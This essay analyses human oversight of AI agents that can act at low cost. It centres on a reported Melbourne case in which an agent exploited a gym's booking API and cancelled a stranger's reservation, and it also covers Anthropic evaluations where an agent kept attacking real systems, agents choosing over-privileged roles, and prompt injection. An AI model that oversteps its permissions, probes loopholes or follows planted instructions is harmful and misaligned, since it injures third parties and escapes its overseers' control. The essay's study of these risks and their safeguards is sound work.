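# Human oversight of AI agents that can act at low cost

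## What it means for an AI agent to act at low cost

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, accounts or other software, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. NDTV describes agents as usually combining a chatbot's language ability with tools that give access to things such as the internet, email and credit cards, and with enough planning ability to carry out a task of many steps. A person states what they want and the agent works out how to get it. Human oversight means the arrangements that let people see and judge what an agent does, and prevent, change or stop it. Oversight is needed because the person who states the goal seldom knows beforehand what the agent will do to reach it, and because someone not mentioned in the goal may bear the consequences.

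On 10 August 2026, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported on a gym booking in Melbourne that illustrates most of the problem and is small enough to follow from start to finish.

### The Melbourne gym booking

Andrew Bird, who works for a company that sells AI products to businesses, had built a personal assistant from OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out tasks by itself, and Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic. He could give it instructions over WhatsApp. According to A1.ro's *Un agent AI a spart sistemul unei săli de sport*, a Romanian retelling of the BBC's report, he had already used it for his email, calendar and restaurant reservations. In April 2026 he turned to it for help with gym bookings. Popular classes filled up fast, and Bird writes in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical* that he had grown tired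 of refreshing the booking page.

The gym let members book only a limited time ahead. Its booking pages displayed this limit, but the software did not enforce it, according to Liming Zhu, a research director at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. A program could therefore ignore the limit by sending its own requests straight to the server through an interface for software (an API). Bird's agent did this, and reported that it had booked him into classes months further ahead than the gym permitted.

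Bird was also fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him up. The agent sent the server a request to cancel the reservation of the person in first place. The request went through because the server did not check that cancellations came from the member who had made the booking. In its message to Bird, which Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* reproduces from ABC, the agent described this as something it had "tested", but the cancellation was real and a stranger lost their place.

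Bird told the agent to undo it. "Bad news — I can't add them back," it replied, according to Business Today. The stranger could rejoin only at the back of the queue, behind Bird. Jungco (2026) reports in *Claude-Powered Agent Exploits Australian Gym API* that the agent conceded it should have done a dry run, a rehearsal that changes nothing. Bird then had it draft an email to the software supplier that explained the flaw, suggested fixes and compared the faulty operations with others for which the server did check the sender's authority.

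Press accounts differ on where Bird ended up in the queue. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* puts him first. Sharma (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym booking system*, has him moving from fourth to third, and both PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* and Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* have him moving up by one. Third is correct. The agent's message, which A1.ro gives from the BBC's report, told Bird that he had gone from fourth to third, as one would expect, since removing one person from the front of a queue moves everyone behind them up by one.

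A second discrepancy matters more for judging the agent. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that Bird asked the agent to move him up. In NDTV's and Sharma's versions, he asked only whether it was possible. If those versions are right, the agent treated a question as an order, and answering "no" would have been enough.

The story rests on Bird's account and on the messages his agent sent him. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642*, an entry in a public register of harms involving AI, dates the event to 30 April 2026 and lists two reports, Bird's post and ABC's. Bird writes in the post that the agent could cancel other members' reservations. The claim that it did cancel one comes from the messages and from what he told reporters. He has since taken the post down without explaining why. The software company told ABC that it did not discuss specific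 security matters, and nobody has identified the person who lost the place. Nothing in the record contradicts Bird, but no outsider has confirmed the technical details. The case is good evidence of how such a harm can happen, but it doesn't show how often it happens.

### The cheapest route

A route is a sequence of actions by which an agent could reach its goal. If Bird's goal was a higher place on the list, the agent had several routes. It could have written to the gym to ask for a favour, waited for other people to drop out, or cancelled their places itself.

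These routes differ in action cost, which is what an action costs the agent and its user in money, time, effort, skill and other people's cooperation. Writing to the gym takes little effort but needs the cooperation of an employee, who would probably refuse. Waiting takes time, and the class might begin first. The cancellation took one request to a server. Most gym members would have lacked the skill to compose that request, but the model already had it. Action cost does not include harm to others, so it leaves out the stranger's loss, which did not fall on Bird or his agent.

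The simple model of agent behaviour is then that, among the routes that reach the goal, the agent takes the one with the lowest action cost. Write *c*(*s*) for the cost of the cheapest harmless route and *c*(*h*) for the cost of the cheapest harmful one. The agent takes the harmful route whenever

*c*(*h*) < *c*(*s*),

provided that nothing in its goal counts the harm. Suppose now that something does. Let *d* be the damage that the harmful route does to other people and *w* the weight that the agent gives to such damage. The agent then takes the harmful route only if

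*c*(*h*) + *w* × *d* < *c*(*s*).

If asking the staff in the gym case costs an illustrative 30 units and the cancellation costs 1, the agent is sure to leave the stranger alone only if it weighs the stranger's loss at more than 29 units. At exactly 29 it is indifferent. If *w* is zero, the size of the damage doesn't affect its choice, and it would remove a hundred strangers as readily as one, as long as the requests had a low cost. If there is no harmless route to the goal, the agent has nothing to compare the harmful route with, so even with a fairly high *w* it takes that route unless it is also allowed to give up and report failure.

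The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber-security agency, published a notice on the gym case the day after ABC's report. ASD (2026) calls the behaviour specification gaming, an established term for when an agent finds a shortcut or loophole that technically achieves the objective but conflicts with what the user meant. Under the cheapest-route model, agents are drawn to loopholes because a loophole is very often an easy route that somebody forgot to make harder.

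The model also explains a pattern Axios observed across dozens of AI breaches, including the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. People set the objective, the agents improvised the means, and when they met a barrier they kept looking for another way through. In the model, a barrier raises the cost of one route, so the agent takes the next cheapest, whether or not that one is any better for third parties. In the CSIRO article, Zhu doubts rules for the same reason: a rule against cancelling other people's bookings would help, but nobody can foresee every route that a capable agent might discover.

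Persistence is not in itself a defect. Alongside the breaches, Axios reports that Claude made a major advance on a 167-year-old mathematical problem after 650 failed ideas, with little from its human overseer beyond encouragement. A failed idea in mathematics harms no third party, so the easiest route that works is a good one there. Problems arise when an agent's route involves other people's affairs.

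The model simplifies in two obvious ways. Developers train their models to decline some harmful actions, so a real agent has learned scruples and its *w* is seldom zero in every case. Real agents also make mistakes: they overlook low-cost routes and misjudge what an action will do. The gym case fits the model imperfectly. To move Bird from fourth place to first, the agent would have had to cancel three reservations, with one more request for each. It cancelled one and then told him what it had done. A scruple may have stopped it, or it may have only meant to find out whether the method worked. The published messages don't settle which. The model provides a default expectation, which is a reason to look for the low-cost harmful route before the agent finds it.

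### Four causes of harm

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley whom PBS consulted, remarked that agents may "go rogue" when they take actions not explicitly outlined in their instructions. That would be too broad as a definition, because every useful agent takes actions nobody outlined, and that is the reason for having one. It would also group together at least four different things that can lead an agent to do harm.

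One is overeager help. The agent understands the facts well enough and wants what the user wants, but it uses means that the user would not have allowed and had no right to allow. This is the most natural reading of the gym case. Bird himself wrote that the bot "was not malicious" and that it was helpful, and its conduct afterwards bears him out so far as it goes, since it disclosed the cancellation unprompted. (It wrote to the software supplier only when he told it to.)

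Honest error is different, because the agent has the facts wrong. CSIRO describes security evaluations at Anthropic in which the testers told agents that they were inside a simulation but mistakenly gave them access to real systems. One model noticed signs that it might be on the open internet, reasoned that the systems could still belong to the exercise, and kept attacking. If the systems had been simulated, the attack would have harmed nobody. The agent in the gym case may also have made an error, if it assumed that it could reverse its test, but no account gives its reasoning on that point.

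Outsiders can also plant instructions, which security specialists call prompt injection. Agents read web pages, emails and documents as they work, and a language model has no fully reliable way to tell text it should only read from text it should obey. If someone had hidden a line on the gym's booking page telling visiting agents to forward their users' card details, an agent might have complied even though none of its user, its developer or the gym wanted this.

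Finally, the cause may be a goal of the agent's own, one that neither the developer nor the user gave it and that it would pursue against their wishes. An agent that acquires access or resources to reach an assigned goal is pursuing what CSIRO calls an intermediate or instrumental goal, which is easily mistaken for a goal of its own. It would presumably stop seeking the access or resources if the assigned goal were removed. Nothing in the gym case suggests that the agent had a goal of its own.

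All four causes involve users who mean no harm. But OpenAI researcher Michael Dalton, quoted by Axios, expects that attackers will soon deploy whole groups of agents deliberately.

Separating the causes matters, even though the stranger loses the place in every case, because different causes need different remedies. Clearer instructions may restrain an overeager agent but will do nothing about a planted order. Better information corrects an honest error, but an agent with a goal of its own could use the same information to pursue that goal. A server that accepts cancellations only from the member who made the booking would have stopped the request regardless of the cause.

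### Where people can step in

The fourth cause also marks the difference between oversight and control. In AI safety research, control means safeguards that should hold even if the agent is deliberately working to defeat them. Oversight also covers agents that are trying to help, so it can draw on their cooperation, for instance by having them ask the user before a doubtful step. Bird learned of the cancellation because his agent told him, which someone designing for control could not have counted on.

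Oversight can take place before, during or after an action. Beforehand, the developer, who builds the model or agent, and the deployer, who puts it to use and sets its permissions, can limit what it is able to do. In the gym case, the AI Incident Database lists Anthropic and OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, among the developers and Bird as a deployer, so a private individual held a role that a whole department might hold in a company. A deployer can also set up an approval gate, where an action waits until a person allows or refuses it. ASD recommends human review and approval particularly where an agent deals with third-party services or other users. In an automated check, a program or a second AI model allows the action, blocks it or passes it on to a person. Zhu points out in the CSIRO article that approval gates and automated checks have an advantage over rules written in advance,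 because it is much easier to see what is wrong with a plan to cancel somebody else's booking than to predict that an agent will come up with it.

While an agent is acting, a person may have an override, the power to halt the agent or replace its decision. An override was of little use to Bird, because the harmful part of the run was a single request. After the action, only repair is possible, and it depends on whether the action was reversible, meaning that someone can undo its effects, including those on other people, without too much expense or trouble. The bookings made months ahead were probably reversible, since Bird could give the places back. The cancellation was not, because even if the stranger rejoined the list, they would be at the back of it.

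Any reviewer, human or machine, who decides whether an action may go ahead can make two kinds of error. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer lets through, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer blocks. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful, and a check lets through 2 of the harmful actions and blocks 49 of the 980 harmless ones. Its false-negative rate is 10% and its false-positive rate is 5%. The check blocks 67 actions in all, 18 harmful and 49 harmless, so nearly three in four of its alarms are false even though both error rates are fairly low. This happens because harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones.

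A check can easily eliminate false negatives by blocking everything, or false positives by allowing everything. False positives can also do damage. CSIRO mentions a company that tried to use commercial AI models to analyse an attack on its systems, but the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they looked too much like an attacker's.

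## Why oversight may matter more when action is easy

Every check on an agent takes time or money and blocks some harmless work, so nobody can check everything, and whoever designs the oversight has to choose where to check. One natural choice is to focus on where action is easiest. The reasoning is that difficulty used to prevent some harmful acts without anyone having planned it. If so, an agent that makes an act easy also removes a safeguard that has to be replaced.

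### Effort as a filter

*Levels of Friction*, by the blogger thezvi, ranks acts by how hard they are to do, from things that happen by default, through legal acts that are easy and then legal acts that are a nuisance, to serious crimes and physical impossibilities. On this account, many institutions work only because some act is a nuisance. A shop can be generous with refunds because asking for one is annoying enough that most people who ask have a real complaint. Courts can manage because suing is slow and expensive. A loophole can go unused because few people know about it and using it takes skill, as in the gym's booking system.

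AI moves many of these acts from "a nuisance" to "hardly any obstacle". Job applications used to be tedious, so people sent few of them and employers could consider the ones they received. Software employers now receive so many AI-assisted applications that, according to thezvi, applying through a public portal is futile.

The effort an act requires is a crude filter against harm, because it deters people who don't want the result enough, however harmless the act. A thief who expects a large haul will make the effort, while someone with a mildly useful idea may not bother. Needing other people's help is a much better filter, because a helper can see what is happening and refuse. If an agent can cancel a stranger's gym booking directly, the employees who could have objected never hear of it.

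One objection is that if agents make everything easier, they make the harmless routes easier too, so a harmful shortcut saves them less. The cheapest-route model supports this. Suppose the harmless route takes 40 units of effort, the harmful one takes 30, and the agent gives the damage to others a weight of 5. The harmful route saves 10 units, which is more than 5, so the agent takes it. If both routes took a hundredth of the effort, the harmful one would save only 0.1 units, and the same weight of 5 would keep the agent on the harmless route. On this view, making all actions easier would make agents behave better.

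But some costs do not fall, because software can supply skill and effort but not another person's consent. Asking the gym's staff for a favour still costs 30 units. The cancellation might have cost 200 units for a member who first had to learn how the server worked, but it now costs 1. The harmless route is often harmless because it involves asking the people concerned, which is also why its cost stays high.

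When actions take little effort, an agent can also make many attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of finding an unguarded route, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100). With ten attempts it is just under 10%, and with 500 it is more than 99%. A person who needs ten minutes per attempt would take almost 17 hours to make 100 and would probably give up long before the end, while an agent that makes one attempt a second would finish in less than two minutes.

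A 1% chance of success per attempt adds up to 63% over a hundred attempts only if the attempts are independent. If the 1% is instead the chance that the system has any unguarded route at all, repeated attempts add little, and the total stays near 1% however long the agent continues. An agent that learns from each failure will do better than 63%. Which case is closest to the truth depends on the system under attack, but an agent that varies its approach after every refusal is doing more than repeating the same attempt.

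If an agent takes two minutes to act, other people have only those two minutes to notice. A lawsuit takes months to prepare, and in that time a lawyer may advise against it, the other side may offer a settlement, or the plaintiff may cool off. An act that is over in a second leaves no time for anyone to step in or reconsider, including the user who asked for it.

thezvi adds a warning about slower effects. People can take surprisingly long to exploit a barrier that has come down, but eventually they do, norms shift quickly, and the new norms are often as sticky as the old ones. A quiet first year after an act becomes easy is therefore weak evidence that its difficulty never mattered.

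### Whether cheap acts are worse acts

One objection is that most of the actions that become easier are harmless or good. thezvi agrees that less friction is better by default and that harmful acts are the exception. The friction argument therefore doesn't imply that easier action makes a larger share of acts harmful. But total harm may well rise with the number of acts, even as the average act gets better.

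A simple model shows how the two claims differ. Suppose an act happens whenever its benefit to the person behind it exceeds its cost, and every act causes an expected harm of 10 to others. An act does more harm than good if its benefit minus its cost is less than 10. Now suppose the cost falls from 50 to 1.

In the first case, benefits are spread evenly from 0 to 100. At a cost of 50, only acts with benefits between 50 and 100 happen, and the 20% with benefits between 50 and 60 are damaging. At a cost of 1, acts with benefits between 1 and 100 happen, and those between 1 and 11, about 10%, are damaging. The damaging share halves because the lower cost allows many acts of middling value that were already worth doing.

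The result reverses if small benefits are much more common than large ones. For example, if the chance that a benefit exceeds *x* is 1/*x* for *x* of at least 1, half of all possible acts have a benefit below 2 and nine in ten have one below 10. The damaging share then rises from 17% (1 − 50/60) at a cost of 50 to 91% (1 − 1/11) at a cost of 1.

| Benefits | Cost of acting | Acts per 100 opportunities | Share doing net damage | Total harm |
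|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 50 | 50 | 20% | 500 |
| Evenly spread | 1 | 99 | 10% | 990 |
| Mostly small | 50 | 2 | 17% | 20 |
| Mostly small | 1 | 100 | 91% | 1,000 |

When action becomes easier, total harm rises about twofold if benefits are evenly spread and about fiftyfold if most are small. Benefits rise too, so the added harm doesn't by itself make easier action worse overall. With evenly spread benefits, the net benefit to everyone, after subtracting effort and harm, rises from 750 to about 3,900 per 100 opportunities. With mostly small benefits, it falls by about 590. The 98 additional acts bring benefits of about 390, but their effort and harm total 1,078, and the two acts that would have happened anyway take only 98 less effort in total.

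The difference between the two cases depends on how quickly benefits become rarer as they get larger. If the decline is exponential, the damaging share of acts is the same at every cost. If it is faster, as when benefits are spread evenly up to a maximum of 100, lowering the cost reduces the damaging share. If it is slower, with a few very large benefits and many tiny ones, lowering the cost increases that share. In the first case of the table, raising the cost from 1 to 50 is a poor check on behaviour, because 39 of the 49 acts it stops would have been worth doing. In the second case, it stops 98 acts, 91 of which would have done net damage.

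thezvi's examples mostly belong with the small benefits. One more job application or dubious refund claim is worth next to nothing to the sender, and there is hardly any limit to how many an agent can send. An agent that assembles documents for an office probably looks more like the even spread, and much of what it does carries no appreciable harm. *Levels of Friction* offers examples and not data, which leaves open how common each pattern is. The model also gives every act the same harm. If the most harmful acts are the ones that somebody wants most, as with a large fraud, then effort was never much of an obstacle to them and its loss changes little.

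Easier acts are plausibly worse when they are worth little to the person behind them and the burden falls on someone else, but this is not true of easier acts in general.

For such acts, thezvi suggests deliberately restoring some friction, preferably as a fee, because someone receives the fee, whereas an hour wasted on the phone benefits nobody. But a fee, like effort, deters harmless acts as well as harmful ones. A reviewer can in principle stop the 91 damaging acts and let the rest through, which is worth paying for if the reviewer is good enough and the harm is large enough.

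### When a review pays

Suppose a person or a program reviews a proposed action that has probability *p* of being harmful. If the action is harmful, the reviewer catches it with probability *q*, which is one minus the false-negative rate. A share *u* of the harm *h* could be undone afterwards, so catching the action prevents a loss of *h*(1 − *u*). The expected gain from the review is therefore *pqh*(1 − *u*).

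The review itself costs *k*, whether or not it turns anything up. With a chance of 1 − *p* the action is harmless. The reviewer then wrongly blocks it at the false-positive rate *f*, and the user loses *d* (here the loss from a wrong block, not damage to a third party). The review therefore pays when

*p* × *q* × *h* × (1 − *u*) > *k* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *d*.

The check described earlier misses 10% of harmful actions and blocks 5% of harmless ones, and 2% of all actions are harmful. If a review costs $2 and a wrong block costs $10, checking an action costs $2.49 on average. The check stops a harmful action 1.8% of the time, so it is worth its cost once the irreversible harm from such an action exceeds about $138. If half the harm is reversible, the total harm must exceed about $277.

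The objection that most easy acts are harmless is a claim about *p*. If only one action in a thousand is harmful, the threshold rises from $138 to nearly $2,800, and reviewing such actions one at a time wastes money when the stakes are small. But if that one harmful action would irrecoverably destroy records worth $100,000, each $2 review still saves $90 on average.

The condition does not include the effort an action takes. A deletion that took a month to prepare does the same damage as one that took a single command, and catching either is worth the same. For a single action, then, the objection that stakes matter more than ease is correct. Wei You Pan, a technology executive at the software vendor MongoDB, argues in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that banks should put human judgement where the risk is. He would send a suspected fraud, a rejected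 loan or a large transfer to a new counterparty to a person, but probably not the assembly of documents within tight permissions. The factors he names are customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty, and they do not include ease. The first two belong to *h*, reversibility is *u*, and uncertainty bears on *p*.

He does allow one exception that the condition does not cover. A bank may need a checkpoint for audit or accountability even if the people staffing it rarely intervene.

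Ease can still affect the terms in the condition through frequency, speed and reversibility. The effect of frequency is the least straightforward. If nothing else changes, a thousand times as many actions means a thousand times as much harm and as many reviews, so each review is as worthwhile as before. But if the extra actions mostly bring small benefits, they are worse on average, which raises *p* insofar as "harmful" means net damage. Human reviewers also have limited hours, so a longer queue makes each review more expensive or more hurried, and hurried reviewers catch less.

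How often an agent acts also affects what the reviewer should look at. For the earlier agent, with its 1% chance of irreversible harm per try, reviewing each try separately is worth the cost only if the harm exceeds about $277. Each try looks innocuous on its own, but approving a plan to keep trying until something works, for up to 100 tries, means accepting a 63% chance of harm. Reviewing that plan is worth the cost if the harm exceeds about $35, even if the review takes ten times as long and costs $20.

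An agent's speed can reduce both *q* and *u*. If a reviewer sees an action only after it has run, *q* is zero and oversight depends entirely on *u*. The longer the agent continues, the smaller *u* becomes, because later actions build on earlier ones and other people begin to rely on the results. A fast agent therefore has to wait for its reviewer at some point, or its deployer has to limit it to actions that can be undone.

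How easy an action is does not determine whether it can be reversed. Renaming a file and sending an email are both easy, but only the renaming can be undone. Easy actions deserve attention because they are likely to be frequent and fast, but a bank that reviewed its easiest actions first would spend its experts' time on minor changes such as renamed files.

The condition includes everyone's losses, but the deployer who decides whether to review does not consider all of them. The cost of the review and of wrong blocks falls mostly on the deployer and its users, while the harm may fall on a stranger. A deployer who bears a tenth of the harm will start reviewing when the harm is about $1,380 rather than $138. Reviews between those two figures would be worthwhile but do not happen. Penalties can narrow that range.

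### What a human check costs

Estimates of the cost of human review are often very high. Pan reports that McKinsey "found" that human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a customer-service agent in banking. The figure comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), which gives 20 to 25% for tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for the use of their models. McKinsey presents the figure as part of its "experience so far", and the article's text does not describe a sample or a method. The figure applies to one kind of task and covers only costs that vary with each run, so it excludes infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. McKinsey notes that token costs are significant for work such as writing code.

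The number is therefore usable as a consultant's estimate for customer service in banking, but it is very weak evidence about agents in general. Taken at face value, it means that people cost roughly three to four times as much as the model, even though they do not review every run. In customer onboarding, a related task, McKinsey expects risk and functional experts to review 10 to 20% of runs. If the same proportion applied to customer service, human review would cost about 14 to 38 times as much as tokens for each reviewed run, and reviewing every run would multiply the oversight bill by five to ten.

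Oversight can still be affordable. In McKinsey's illustrative example of opening a bank account, two to four teams of people supervise five to seven agents, and the total cost per customer, including oversight, falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30.

When agents can act at low cost, oversight becomes the first place to look for further savings, and higher volume adds to the temptation to cut it. In one of McKinsey's examples, an agent that onboards 2,500 customers a year costs $10,000 to $15,000, and doubling the number of customers adds only about $5,000. The first 2,500 customers therefore cost $4 to $6 each, and the next 2,500 about $2 each. McKinsey advises companies to redesign their workflows so that fewer cases need a person and reviews become simpler. That is sensible if it removes needless reviews, but simpler reviews may also catch less. The savings appear in the next quarter's accounts,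 while any harm the reviews miss may take years to appear there, if it ever does.

### Automation running ahead of verification

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a model of the whole economy on the difference between the cost of doing a task and the cost of checking it. They line up all tasks from the easiest to automate (*i* = 0) to the hardest (*i* = 1). In the simplified version of the model, automating a task costs

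*A*(*i*) = *i* / *K*,

where *K* stands for computing power combined with the knowledge that AI systems can draw on. Verifying the result costs

*V*(*i*) = wage × *t*(*i*) / *S*,

where *t*(*i*) is the time until it becomes clear whether the result was any good, and *S* is the stock of human experience. That time may be milliseconds for a programming error that a compiler reports at once, or years for an investment in a start-up. It enters the cost because whoever vouches for a result stays answerable until the truth comes out, even if the checking itself took an afternoon.

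Firms automate a task if the cost of automating it, *A*(*i*), is below the wage, and they can afford to verify it if the cost of verification, *V*(*i*), is below a budget *B*. Tasks that meet both conditions are safe to hand over. Tasks that are not cheaper to automate stay with people, whether or not firms can afford to verify them. The problem is tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, which Catalini and colleagues call the Runaway Risk Zone.

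Suppose, for illustration, that the wage is 1 and that half of the tasks at every level of difficulty are affordable to verify. At *K* = 0.4, agents take over 40% of tasks, and half of those are too expensive to verify, so the danger zone holds 20% of all tasks. Doubling *K* raises that share to 40%. Once *K* reaches 1, agents do every task and the zone holds 50%. The zone grows because the extra computing power lets agents do more tasks without making any of them cheaper to verify.

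In the model, verification can also get worse, because people gain experience by doing the work or practising on simulations and lose it over time. In the long run, their experience, *S*, is proportional to the hours they put in. If automation halves those hours, *S* eventually halves and every check costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop, and they cite a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The remaining experts' corrections and audit logs also become training data for the next generation of agents, so careful oversight speeds up the automation it is meant to keep up with.

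If this is right, agents would remove the effort that used to filter actions and also weaken the human capacity that ought to replace that filter. The reasoning is coherent, but it depends heavily on several assumptions.

The model assumes that unverified work by agents adds nothing to productive capacity, and that it drains resources to the extent that the agents' aims diverge from human intent. A correct but unchecked translation would therefore be worth nothing. This comes close to assuming away the objection that most easy actions are harmless. In the review condition, an unchecked action is harmful only with probability *p*, so if *p* is low, leaving a large share of actions unverified may be tolerable.

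The paper's treatment of experience is also unsettled. In the simplified model, a loss of experience makes checking more expensive. In an extension, experts' pay rises faster than their experience, so under the same formula more experience makes checking more expensive. Read literally, this means a loss of experience would make checking cheaper, and the missing junior loop would reverse. The two results can be reconciled if scarcity raises experts' pay enough to outweigh this effect. The paper mentions such scarcity, but the direction of the result depends on this additional assumption.

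The simplified model also fixes the verification budget. When Catalini and colleagues later let firms choose the budget, a firm with more agents at work spends more on verification because it has more to lose. Cheaper action would then lead to some additional oversight, but only to the extent that the firm pays for the failures. If it pays for none of them, the budget falls to the minimum.

Another objection is that checking gets easier too. Some answers, such as the paper's examples of mathematical proofs and protein structures, were always easy to check because one can confirm them without knowing how the machine reached them. The paper also predicts that better monitoring tools and tamper-proof records will make checking easier. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about what it still calls a working paper, describes the time a person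 needs for checking as fixed by biology, which is a stronger claim than the model requires. Against the objection, MIT Sloan reports that programmers who review AI-written code line by line face more of it than anyone can realistically audit, and that the code often ships anyway. This is an observation about current practice, not a measurement, but it is consistent with the model.

The most important way to make checking cheaper is to have a second AI system do it. In Catalini and colleagues' model, the cost of such a check falls as computing power grows, just as the cost of automation does, so on cost alone the gap between the two could close. They reject this solution because they think the checker and the agent share blind spots and so fail together. They represent this with a penalty factor that they assume is much greater than one but do not estimate.

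The paper doesn't fit the rest of its core model to data either. It proves the model's propositions mathematically, and its charts plot illustrative curves. Its historical cases, such as the stock-market Flash Crash of 2010 and the failure of Zillow's house-buying business in 2021, show automated systems going wrong quickly, but not that verification is falling further behind.

The review condition implies a more modest benefit from cheap automated checks. If *k* is zero in the example with 2% harmful actions, the threshold drops from $138 to about $27. It stays above zero because wrong blocks still cost something even when the check is free. The check's value then depends on *q*. If the checker misses exactly those actions that the agent was wrong to propose, *q* is close to zero for the cases that matter, and even a free check is worthless. One can measure how often this happens by giving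 the checker actions already known to be harmful and counting the ones it lets through.

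## Limits set before the agent acts

Even a good checker lets some harmful actions through, and a fast agent may finish before anyone looks. A designer can rely less on people's attention by making harmful actions harder or impossible beforehand. In the gym example, any obstacle that raised the cost of the cancellation from 1 unit to more than 30 would have made asking the staff the lower-cost option, even for an agent that gave the stranger's loss no weight.

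An agent that meets an obstacle tries the next easiest route, so a list of forbidden actions works only if its writer has foreseen every harmful one. A list of permitted actions blocks all others, including those nobody thought of, so its writer needs to foresee only what the task requires.

### Narrow permissions

Least privilege is the security rule that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. In an example from *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), an agent that has to summarise the open issues of one code repository needs two read-only tools, both limited to that repository. With only these tools, it cannot delete a file, whether through overeagerness, error or a planted instruction. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this protection should hold as agents grow more capable, because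 nobody can misuse a credential that isn't there. That holds for credentials the agent lacks, but a more capable agent may also find more harmful uses for the ones it has.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes several ways to narrow permissions: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, which objects and amounts a call may name, how much data comes back, and how much authority the agent may pass to a sub-agent. The objects matter most in the gym case. Permission to "manage bookings" would have covered the cancellation unless it was limited to Andrew Bird's bookings.

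Setting permissions takes work, and harmless tasks stall when one is missing. Organisations mostly avoid both problems by granting more permissions than needed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* cites one vendor's analysis in which accounts on cloud services used 1% of their permissions, and another study that found excessive permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the software platform GitHub. Those figures describe ordinary software, but agents don't seem to use permissions more sparingly. In a test with 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than they needed in over 30% of cases. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which Claude had to set up read-only access to billing and chose a role with full administrative control of the account, which an automated check caught.

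Leaving the choice to the agent is therefore unwise, and most systems enforce least privilege outside the model, according to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026). These controls are often crude. For example, *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) mentions an agent called IronClaw that has only four permissions to govern its tools.

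Permissions may be easier to tailor to each task for agents than they were for employees. Companies used to grant permissions by role because nobody could set up a person's accounts again for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the necessary permissions when it assigns the work. *Authorization Architectures* warns that the boundaries of a task can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may contain requests that go beyond what the user intended.

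### Server checks, copies and rehearsals

The owner of the system on which an agent acts can also set limits. An authorisation check tests whether the sender of a request may take that action on that object. The gym's server failed to check this for cancellations. Such a check works against every agent, including those whose deployers took no precautions, but the owner pays for it while much of the benefit goes to other people. It also tests only authority, so an agent with Bird's own login could pass a perfect check and cancel all of Bird's classes.

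*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) points out that checks are easier when an agent calls a defined software interface, because each request names an operation and its arguments. Enforcing the same policy is harder if the agent performs the operation by clicking through a web page.

An isolated test environment, or sandbox, lets the agent work on a copy so that mistakes do not reach the original. This suits programming, where an agent can edit a copy for hours before a person accepts the result. It is poorly suited to gym bookings, because a booking made in a copy does not reserve a place. Isolation can also fail, as it did in the security evaluations where testers mistakenly gave agents access to real systems. Good behavior in a sandbox is also limited evidence of how an agent will behave elsewhere. Zhu and Cai note that benchmarks can measure success at a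 task while leaving out real credentials and the people affected.

A dry run lists what an action would change before the agent takes it. In the gym case, the list would have contained one line, the removal of another member's reservation. A dry run takes only a little time, but the system the agent is acting on has to support it, and a person or program has to read the list. If other people are using the system, the list may be out of date by the time the agent acts.

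### Delays and a second person's consent

A delay gives people time to notice what an agent is about to do, but it helps only if they do notice. If the gym's software had held each cancellation for an hour and notified the member whose booking it was, that member could have objected. The delay alone would not have helped.

A delay also holds up every harmless action. If 2% of actions are harmful, it holds up 49 harmless ones for each harmful one. The wait does little harm when the agent is changing bank details, but much more when it is blocking a stolen card. Delays therefore suit actions that are hard to undo and seldom urgent.

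Requiring a second person's consent restores a check that agents otherwise remove. That person may be a colleague who has to confirm a large payment, or someone who stands to lose from the action, such as the member at the front of the queue. The rule stops an agent that has misled or misunderstood one user, but it takes a second person's time and adds some waiting. It fails if the agent has access to both people's accounts. Two colleagues who each miss 10% of harmful actions will together miss 1% if their mistakes are independent, but close to 10% if both rely on the same misleading summary.

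### Caps and bounded loss

Suppose a shop lets an agent issue refunds of up to £50 each, and at most 40 a day. The most it can lose through refunds is

40 × £50 = £2,000 a day.

The shop can work this out without knowing anything about the agent's reasoning, as long as the payment system, not the agent, counts the refunds. The cap limits how fast the shop loses money, but the total loss depends on how soon somebody notices, and could reach £14,000 after a week. If the count restarts at midnight, the agent can issue 40 refunds just before and 40 just after, and lose £4,000 within minutes. Applying the cap to any 24-hour period prevents this.

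The cap also delays some customers. A customer owed £80 has to wait for an employee, and so do 20 others on a day with 60 valid claims. Lowering the limit to 30 refunds would reduce the worst case to £1,500 but delay customers on more days. However, the cap leaves employees with fewer refunds to review. In the earlier example, a review was worth its cost only if the irreversible harm exceeded about $138, so the shop can reasonably approve a £50 refund without one.

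The £2,000 limit applies only to what the cap counts. An agent can refuse refunds that customers are owed, or send their addresses to the wrong person, without using any of its allowance. In another of Anthropic's internal cases, an upload to a company drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, which would have cost nothing. A cap on the number of actions has a similar weakness, because a single command can delete a million files.

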